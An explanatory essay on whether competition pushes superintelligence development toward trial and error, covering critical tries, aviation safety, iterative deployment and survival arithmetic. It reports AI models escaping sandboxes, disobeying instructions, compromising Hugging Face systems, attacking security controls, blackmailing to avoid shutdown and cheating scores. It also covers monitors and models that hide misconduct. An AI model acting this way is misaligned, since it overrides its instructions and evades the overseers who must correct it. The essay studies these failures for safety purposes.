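# Will a race to superintelligence make trial and error the default way of building it?

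## What trial-and-error development is, and what the question asks

Trial-and-error development means building and correcting a system through repeated attempts, without first showing that an attempt is safe. For example, an AI developer can try to make its systems safe by releasing a model, watching what goes wrong as people use it, patching the faults and applying the lessons to the next model. Alternatively, it can stop before training and show, with evidence, that the system it plans to build will be safe enough. Trial-and-error development is also called many-shot development, though "many-shot" also refers to an unrelated technique of prompting a language model with many worked examples.

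OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made a case for each approach within ten weeks in 2026. On 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described OpenAI's internal use of a new model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for frontier systems, the most capable of the day. The company aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. It admits that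 AI may not allow the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a developer can demand evidence before training and still expect surprises afterwards. But if the evidence is missing, a developer working by trial and error trains the system anyway and learns from the result, while one bound to a safety case has to wait.

The difference matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In December 2026, the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported on a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). They want to limit how far such systems may exceed human abilities, and they want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability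 threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep developing without putting those that take more precautions at a disadvantage. This assumes that caution puts companies at a competitive disadvantage today. If that disadvantage is large enough, trial and error could become the ordinary way of building superintelligence even if no developer would choose it when working alone.

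### Attempts, failures and races

An attempt is the training, testing or release of one new AI system that could fail in a new way. Release is the most visible kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify their decisions, distinguishes development (designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards) from deployment (giving a system to certain users or applying it to certain real tasks). Things can go wrong in both. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI gives its account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). A month later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models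 internally grow with the models' capabilities.

The Hugging Face break-in was a survivable failure, one after which people can still find and correct the cause. OpenAI investigated and then restructured the systems in which it trains and tests models. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any later attempt. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. As long as no AI systems have that ability, people are protected because a takeover would fail. Once some do, people's safety depends on what those systems choose to do.

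A critical try may be unlikely to fail. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a newly bought bottle of water, which is a critical try with respect to deadly poison but worries nobody. People also learn from lesser failures before a critical try, and from ordinary research. But they may not know when the critical try is happening. This is a particular problem for trial and error, because a developer that treats every attempt as correctable will treat the critical one the same way unless something identifies it beforehand.

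A race is competition in which each developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. The default is what developers do when no rule or agreement makes them do otherwise. If a law required every company to write safety cases and they all complied, their conduct would therefore reveal little about the default. A voluntary pause by one competitor is more informative. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that in 2026 it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The pause is ambiguous evidence that competitors can be cautious, because the American outlet TechCrunch, which InfoCom cites, links it to a series of security incidents, and stopping after something has gone wrong is also part of trial and error when it works as intended.

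### How developers make an AI system

AI developers train their systems rather than specify their behaviour line by line. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the process in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes. A modern system is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numbers representing the strengths of connections between simple units. At the start these numbers are empty or random, so when the network receives a task, its answer is close to random. The network then receives feedback on how good the answer was, or on what would have been better, and the training procedure uses this feedback to strengthen some connections and weaken others. After enough rounds the network performs the task well, but its makers know little about how it does so. Someone who wanted to know why the chess program AlphaZero made a certain move would find only the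 numbers, not a rule about controlling the centre of the board.

Karnofsky's phrase "black-box trial-and-error" strictly describes the training of a single system, where software makes the corrections. In trial-and-error development, people make the corrections from one system to the next. The two are connected because developers choose the network's structure, data and scoring, but have to run the system and observe it to find out how it behaves. Better methods of understanding how networks work internally would weaken this connection. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers could decode only parts of large networks, or the whole of very small ones.

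Observation happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out the company's own sequence:

- In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The company relies heavily on containment and monitoring at this point because it is less certain of the model's alignment, that is, whether the model acts as its makers intend.
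- In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work.
- In external deployment, the model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

A safety review separates each stage from the next. Each new stage gives the model access to more of the world, which can bring out behaviour that the earlier stage did not. The failures that OpenAI described in July appeared this way, after testing and during internal use.

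Other hazardous industries do more of the analysis in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power and medicine. The American nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug approval generally requires studies of a drug's effects on indicators chosen beforehand. The possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer, from cyberattacks to the loss of human control. The gravest involve systems that do not exist yet, so there are no past incidents from which to calculate failure rates. Karnofsky suspects that well-grounded answers may not be available until dangerous systems exist, when the danger may already be significant. A developer asked to prove that a system is safe before building it could then find that much of the necessary evidence comes only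 from building it.

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, note that drug development also appears to involve trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. This comparison weakens the idea that not understanding how something works is dangerous in itself. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a bad drug harms the people who take it, and everyone else can still withdraw it and develop another.

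### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about AI and trial and error often run together three different questions:

1. Does a race make trial and error the usual method?
2. Does the method catch problems in time?
3. Is it wise to use the method when one failure could be final?

Whether a race makes trial and error the default depends on why developers use it, as well as how common it is. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that the leading companies built, released and improved products without waiting for rigorous analyses of them. But he connects this with the general culture of technology companies, which prefer to ship early and learn from feedback. The opacity of neural networks is another possible cause, and it would affect even a developer with no rivals.

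OpenAI also argues that the method is good for safety. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, it wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap. It therefore treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and reasons that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that this reasoning puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay, and tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

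Trial and error has many possible causes, so the claim about a race holds to the extent that developers with rivals make attempts earlier, take larger steps or spend less time learning between attempts than they would without rivals.

Whether trial and error catches problems in time depends on the systems and the tests. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives four reasons why an AI that passes its tests might still be dangerous. It may have become good at hiding misconduct. It may behave well while people are in control and differently once it has the chance to take control itself. Present systems may lack the abilities that researchers need to study, in which case testing them is like studying human medicine only on mice. And AI far beyond human ability would have no precedent to learn from. These reasons cast doubt on testing but do not establish that it will fail. OpenAI, which is much more hopeful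 about learning from use, still describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems".

A race can make trial and error universal even if the method misses the most important fault. For example, two companies might each release a new model every few months, because the one that waited would lose its customers, and both might promptly fix every fault their users report. If the models shared a flaw that stayed hidden until a model was capable enough to resist correction, the companies would have an excellent record of repairs until they released that model. Conversely, a single laboratory without competitors might use trial and error only because it cannot understand how its own networks work, and might proceed in such small steps that it finds every serious flaw while the flaw is still harmless.

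Whether the method is wise is a separate question that depends on the stakes and the other options, as Karnofsky's own views show. In Cold Takes he warns that ambitious use of black-box trial and error carries a substantial risk of AI takeover. But in 2024 he recommended early release and iteration for the policies by which companies manage AI risk, arguing that mature risk management could take decades. (He disclosed there that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and has financial exposure to both companies.) The two views are compatible only if a company can revise a weak policy before it allows a critical try.

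The main alternatives to trial and error differ in how much they ask of developers:

- **Showing safety first.** A developer would need a mathematical proof or, more realistically, a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.
- **Pacing.** Developers would hold the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, which OpenAI wants laboratories and governments to bring about together.
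- **Not building superintelligence, at least for now.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe uses of AI.

A developer can combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before release once a model reaches a capability level called "High", and also during development once it reaches "Critical". Below those levels, the company has more room to learn from use. If developers responded to competition by raising such thresholds, they could extend trial and error to more dangerous systems without abolishing their safety checks.

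## How trial and error makes a technology safer

Trial and error improves safety when people respond to a failure by making a change that prevents similar failures. This takes several steps, and the method can fail at any of them.

### The correction cycle

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth calls trial and error the iterative design loop and observes that it works well in most technical fields. The loop has seven stages: developers try something, it fails, they detect the failure, diagnose it, correct it, check the correction, and try again. OpenAI went through all seven in 2026 with its model for long-running work.

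OpenAI tried the model out through limited, monitored use inside the company. One failure came during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, where the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted a public entry.

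Because OpenAI was monitoring the model, staff detected this and other unwanted behaviour and paused access. They diagnosed several causes. The model kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. It also remembered its instructions less well in long sessions. The company's controls checked each action separately, so a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved.

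OpenAI's corrections included training the model to retain instructions and adding a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. To test these changes, staff replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

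The replay was a limited check because it covered only known failures and could not reproduce them exactly. The repair also didn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already copied the model's technique. The copying was harmless, but it shows that people can survive a failure they can't reverse.

The cycle depends on six conditions, each of which keeps it from stopping at a particular point:

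1. The failure is survivable. Otherwise nobody is in a position to carry out the later stages.
2. Somebody notices it. People do not correct a fault that they have not seen, and a clean record may encourage them to try something bigger.
3. People can find its cause. If they cannot, they may remove the symptom and leave the fault.
4. The correction carries over to the next system. A repair that works only on the old design protects nobody who uses the new one.
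5. People finish the correction before the next attempt. Otherwise they repeat the failure, perhaps on a larger scale.
6. People keep the power to correct. They must be able to stop, change or withdraw the system even if its owner, or the system itself, resists.

Most of these conditions can be partly met. Engineers with an incomplete diagnosis may still make a useful repair, and they may notice a fault next year that they missed today. But the first condition can't be partly met, because a failure that prevents all further attempts also prevents engineers from getting better at meeting the other five.

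### How aviation meets the six conditions

Commercial aviation is the standard example of a technology that became safe by learning from its failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
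| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in roughly half a century. Better engines, simulators and air traffic control all contributed, so the table does not isolate the effect of learning from accidents. The history of particular accidents shows more clearly how that learning works.

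The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of modifications to address what they thought were the likely causes. Flights resumed in March, although nobody had established the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

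This time the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The navy raised much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because the pressure changes had cracked the metal near the corner of an opening. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and the Comet returned to passenger service in 1958.

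The crashes killed everyone on board, but they were survivable failures for aviation because they left the engineers, the other aircraft and the authorities intact. Near-accidents are much easier to overlook than crashes, so aviation needed a separate reform to learn from them. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the American space agency NASA began running a confidential system through which aviation staff report such events. NASA removes the reporters' names and shares the lessons across the industry.

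Independent investigators help find the causes of accidents. In the United States, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The board recommends changes but does not regulate the industry, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. Under international rules, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for companies and crews to disclose mistakes.

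OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial counterpart to crash investigation in AI. In November 2026 the company began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But the arrangement is voluntary and involves only one company, whereas crash investigators get their powers from the law.

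Corrections made to one aircraft often apply to others because metal fatigue follows the same physics in every pressurised cabin, and because an aircraft design stays in use for decades. A regulator can order every operator of a design to make the same repair. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models within months, and a model trained in a new way may not have the same faults as the last one, or may not respond to the same repair.

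Airlines have sometimes flown an aircraft before its faults were fully corrected. The Comet returned to service this way in March 1954. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The American regulator sent pilots instructions and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the type. They could still do this because they had the legal authority and the aircraft had no means of resisting.

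Aviation is weaker evidence for unaided trial and error than it first appears, because regulators also require evidence that a design is safe before it carries passengers. The Comet shows why such evidence may not be enough. De Havilland had put a section of the cabin through many thousands of pressure cycles, and it held. But engineers had earlier subjected the same section to unusually high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. After the crashes, engineers corrected the test as well as the aircraft.

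### Wildavsky's case against trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued against "trial without error", the principle that nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm.

Wildavsky argued that people cannot foresee all the consequences of a new technology, and that they discover many of them only by using it. A rule that forbids a trial until its safety is known therefore prevents people from getting the experience they need to learn whether it is safe. The rule also blocks new technology that could reduce existing dangers. For example, a regulator that keeps a drug off the market protects people from being poisoned by it but also prevents it from curing anyone. Since the same technologies bring both harm and protection, Wildavsky thought that a society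 that refused all new risks could end up less safe.

Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means being able to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and learn from them. Anticipation suits a danger that people can predict with confidence and know how to prevent. Where they lack that knowledge, he generally favoured resilience, because people who guard against the wrong danger use up resources they will need for the real one.

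He defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers in order to avoid or reduce large ones. He wanted many independent people to make the trials, so that one person's mistake would stay local and others could learn from it. His defence does not cover a critical try in building AI, because a failure there would be large and widespread, and nobody could learn from it.

A supporter of AI development can reply that today's systems are the small trials Wildavsky recommended, and that stopping them would forfeit knowledge people will need later. This is a fair reading of his argument, but it depends on knowing that a given trial is still small. Wildavsky also doubted that people could predict what new technologies will do, and knowing that a trial is small requires predicting how much harm it could cause.

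### Iterative deployment

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) proposed learning from the deployment of less powerful versions of the technology, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The company argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it.

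This was a conditional plan for avoiding critical tries, or for making them less novel when they came. OpenAI expected to grow more cautious as its systems approached artificial general intelligence, and it wanted safety to advance faster relative to capabilities. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those harms.

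OpenAI's statement of March 2025 made the argument depend more openly on steady progress, which would let lessons from one system carry over to the next. OpenAI observed that people had judged its release of ChatGPT by whether they expected steady progress or a sudden leap. It also accepted that some models might be too risky for ordinary use. It might test such a model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had helped develop. These options make a failure easier to survive, but developers learn less about how the model behaves in open use.

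The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. It also objects to the implication that only companies building such systems can produce worthwhile evidence. OpenAI and MIRI disagree partly about how much theory and laboratory research can establish in advance. But even if developers would learn more from experience, some mistakes may be too harmful to risk.

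OpenAI's leaders defended the policy again in November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a conference held by the New York Times. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Sam Altman called iterative deployment the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only after a product is released. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), reported that he described the year's break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons in a learning process. Greg Brockman recalled a debate, before OpenAI first let outside programmers use its models, about whether to withhold the systems until they were completely finished. He considered withholding them the most frightening option.

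Brockman's comparison supports gradual release over building a powerful system in isolation and then switching it on. It has little bearing on developers who stop at a certain capability, or who experiment extensively without releasing the result. Altman wanted a change of pace. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes him as saying that it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four.

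OpenAI does have some evidence that it can carry a correction over to a new model. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test that gives a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra, the newer model, never did. The result is encouraging about that particular failure, but OpenAI designed the test around a fault it already knew about, and Astra might fail in some other way.

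Trial and error makes a technology safer only if somebody notices the failures, and this may be getting harder. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that models have become more difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable. It therefore wants monitorability, meaning how reliably people can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour, to be the main criterion for letting developers pass the first of its proposed capability thresholds. Developers would then have to show that they can learn from failures before making the next attempt.

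### Can safeguards evolve with the models?

Many researchers outside OpenAI also expect to have several chances. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times and recover. He believes no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, since each one needs enormous capital, improves slowly during training and has so far continued a smooth trend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which reports his view, also describes "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce a kind of misbehaviour to study it and try out remedies. They let people learn from failures on a small scale, much as Wildavsky recommended.

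Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a more detailed case for this optimism in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He had been nervous in early 2025 because developers were using more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated on tests, lied and, in experiments, were mostly willing to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Anthropic then measured its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. A fairly simple set of training data and prompts reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing.

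Leike wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, and then have it work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. He expects such a researcher to emerge from many incremental improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way. People would still be able to read and understand its work, because they do alignment research themselves.

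He acknowledges that the evidence is limited, because researchers are still working "on easy mode", where they can understand what today's models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model will be more like raising its score on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. He also thinks that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could leave little time for the hardest part. His argument therefore depends on corrections keeping pace with capabilities just when he expects capabilities to accelerate.

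A reader commenting on the essay argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model, or closely related models, may make the same errors of judgement. If so, a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers could have less independent checking than aviation gets from a single outside board.

### What automated researchers have corrected

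Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of Leike's plan in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, they chose a small open model that clearly showed the failure. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train it out.

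Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours, and the agents could see one another's results. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. For each failure, the researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. This meant an agent could not succeed by raising one score and neglecting the rest.

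According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions. Most of those 39 reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

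The repairs may have had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check was too coarse to detect moderate losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, without triggering a rejection.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

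This contest was uneven, and the researchers decline to treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score exaggerates its quality because some of the variation is luck. In Anthropic's most striking result, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. Those figures compare the agents' average across several runs with the average of six human proposals. The best automated method on deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison does show that a machine can propose, test and revise ideas very quickly once it has a score to improve.

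A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan, in which AI systems help to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found training data that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. Anthropic's full procedure closed 72% in the released model. The two models were very close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the result is little evidence of how well a weaker system could correct a much stronger one.

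The study tests whether failures can be corrected, but not whether they can be discovered, because people had already identified all ten and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Without a test, an automated researcher has no score to improve. They also expect some failures to appear only during days of independent work, and trials that long may make safety advance more slowly than capabilities. OpenAI's long-running model was a mild case of both problems. Its tendency to get out of a sandbox appeared in long sessions, and the company wrote tests for it only after it had happened.

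## The arithmetic of repeated attempts when one failure is final

People survived every AI failure that developers corrected in 2026. Suppose instead that each new attempt carries a small probability p of a final failure. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the probability of surviving n of them is:

survival = (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of final failure, a developer that makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through them. If five developers make ten attempts each, there are 50 attempts, and a final failure in any of them stops everyone. The chance of survival is then 0.99^50, or about 60%, even though each developer could truthfully describe its own programme as 90% safe.

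The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate. It multiplies the chance that a new system could disempower humanity by the chance that it would if it could, so a 10% chance of each gives 1%. Since p is close to zero while AI systems are too weak to take over, the count of attempts should start only when p becomes appreciable.

### Learning has to be fast enough

A constant p leaves out the main benefit of trial and error, which is learning. Suppose the first dangerous attempt carries a 5% risk, and developers learn enough from each attempt to cut the risk of the next by a fifth. The risks are then 5%, 4%, 3.2% and so on, and the chance of surviving an endless series of attempts is about 78%.

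With slower learning, by contrast, the chance of surviving every attempt can fall towards zero as attempts continue, even though the risk of each new attempt does too. This happens if, for example, the risk of attempt number k is 5% divided by k, which makes it 2.5% on the second attempt and 0.5% on the tenth.

| Risk per attempt | Survival after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Endless attempts |
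|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 5%, falling by a fifth each time | 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 5% divided by k | 86% | 77% | 69% | 0 |

In general, long-run survival is possible only if the risks of all the attempts have a finite sum. When the risks are small, the chance of survival is close to e^(−sum), where e is about 2.718. In the 78% case, the sum is 25%. In the slow case, the sum is 5% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the equivalent rule for continuous risk. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the total hazard over all future time is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

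Nobody will make endless attempts, and over a shorter series the starting risk can matter more than the long-run trend. In the table, the slow learners are ahead after ten attempts because their risk halves immediately, and they fall behind only after about 85. If people expect to need a few dozen dangerous attempts to build a superintelligence they can trust, making the first few safer may help more than ensuring that the risk eventually vanishes.

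### Which way the assumptions err

Assuming that attempts are independent usually overstates the total risk, because AI systems built in similar ways probably share their flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current training methods contain a hidden fault that gives every attempt a 2% risk, and that there is no risk without the fault. The first attempt carries an average risk of 1%, but the chance of surviving 50 attempts is 68%, compared with 60% if the attempts were independent, because all the danger lies in the case where the fault exists. Whether or not the attempts are independent, the total risk can't exceed the sum of their separate risks. Dependence can also increase the risk, for instance if one company's apparent success persuades its rivals to hurry.

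Treating the developers as equal errs in the other direction, by understating the risk. Suppose four of the five are careful, with a risk of 0.25% per attempt, and the fifth is careless, with a risk of 4%. The average is still 1%, and if each makes ten attempts, the chance of survival is still about 60%. But the careless developer may also be faster. If it makes 22 of the 50 attempts and the others make seven each, the chance of survival drops to 38%. The careful developers can do little about this by improving their own systems, because they contribute less than a tenth of the risk.

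The 78% figure also assumes that everyone learns from every attempt. If five developers keep their lessons secret, each has to reduce its risk of failure from 5% on its own, and the chance that all five succeed is about 28%. Sharing lessons, as aviation does through reports of near-accidents, therefore improves the odds.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that learning reduces the risk steadily. Each system is normally more capable than the last, which may make it more dangerous. If greater capability raises the risk by a quarter each time, it cancels a one-fifth reduction from learning, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The risk then stays at 5%, and the chance of surviving ten attempts is 60% rather than 80%. Learning may also slow down as researchers use up the easier ideas. But a breakthrough in understanding neural networks could remove much of the risk at once, in which case assuming steady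 learning would be too pessimistic.

### What a clean record proves

Developers don't know p, but they can ask what their record rules out. After n attempts without a final failure, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for large n the answer is approximately:

upper bound = 3 / n

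Fifty clean attempts therefore give a bound of about 6%. That is weak reassurance, because if the risk per attempt were that high, another 50 attempts would again have only a 5% chance of passing without catastrophe. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean attempts. Five companies that each released four new systems a year would need 15 years to make that many.

The bound also applies only to trials under the same conditions. De Havilland's test of the Comet cabin was misleading for this reason. Similarly, 3,000 clean runs in a sandbox give a bound of 0.1% only for that model in that sandbox, not for a more capable model or a model that has a real opportunity to take control.

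Tests that can detect danger without causing a catastrophe would help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify clearly terrible systems but usually cannot tell these two apart. They still improve the outcome in his model, provided the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

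### Why survivors have never seen a final failure

People who look back over past attempts will always count zero final failures, however dangerous the attempts were. *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, describes this problem. The "shadow" is the part of history missing from every record because nobody could have lived to observe it.

The problem first arose with natural disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) discusses the impact that contributed to a mass extinction about 65 million years ago. Humans would have evolved only if the impact's strength fell within a narrow range, so the geological record they can study is a biased sample of what impacts do.

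Suppose half of 1,000 planets suffer a catastrophe that only one in ten of them survives. Then 500 planets have had no catastrophe and 50 have survived one. Observers on these 550 planets would find a catastrophe in about 9% of their histories, although the true rate was 50%.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raises the same objection to the argument that physics experiments must be safe because the Earth has lasted so long. It proposes a way to avoid the bias when setting an upper bound on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes. That bound covers dangers unrelated to human activity, so it does not apply to a technology people are still inventing.

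People disagree about whether survivors should treat a clean record as evidence of low risk. Suppose developers begin by thinking it equally likely that each attempt carries a 1% risk or a 10% risk, and they then survive 20 attempts. They had an 82% chance of surviving if the risk was 1%, and a 12% chance if it was 10%. By the ordinary rules of probability, they should now give the 10% figure only about a 13% chance of being correct. The opposing view is that the record is uninformative, because anyone able to do this calculation must have survived, whichever figure is correct, so the chance stays at 50%.

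The ordinary calculation seems better suited to AI because the developers were alive before the first attempt and could have predicted that they would probably not survive 20 attempts with a 10% risk each. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has a similar reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Observers who evolved after an asteroid impact could not have made a prediction before it. But even if the developers' record justifies some comfort, the 3/n bound limits how much.

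### When speed lowers the risk and when it raises it

The calculations so far ignore the time between attempts, which matters because some dangers grow with time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk is danger that accrues with time spent at a capability level, such as the monthly chance that a system already in use escapes control. Step risk is danger incurred by moving to a higher level, such as the chance that a newly trained system turns out to be hostile. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

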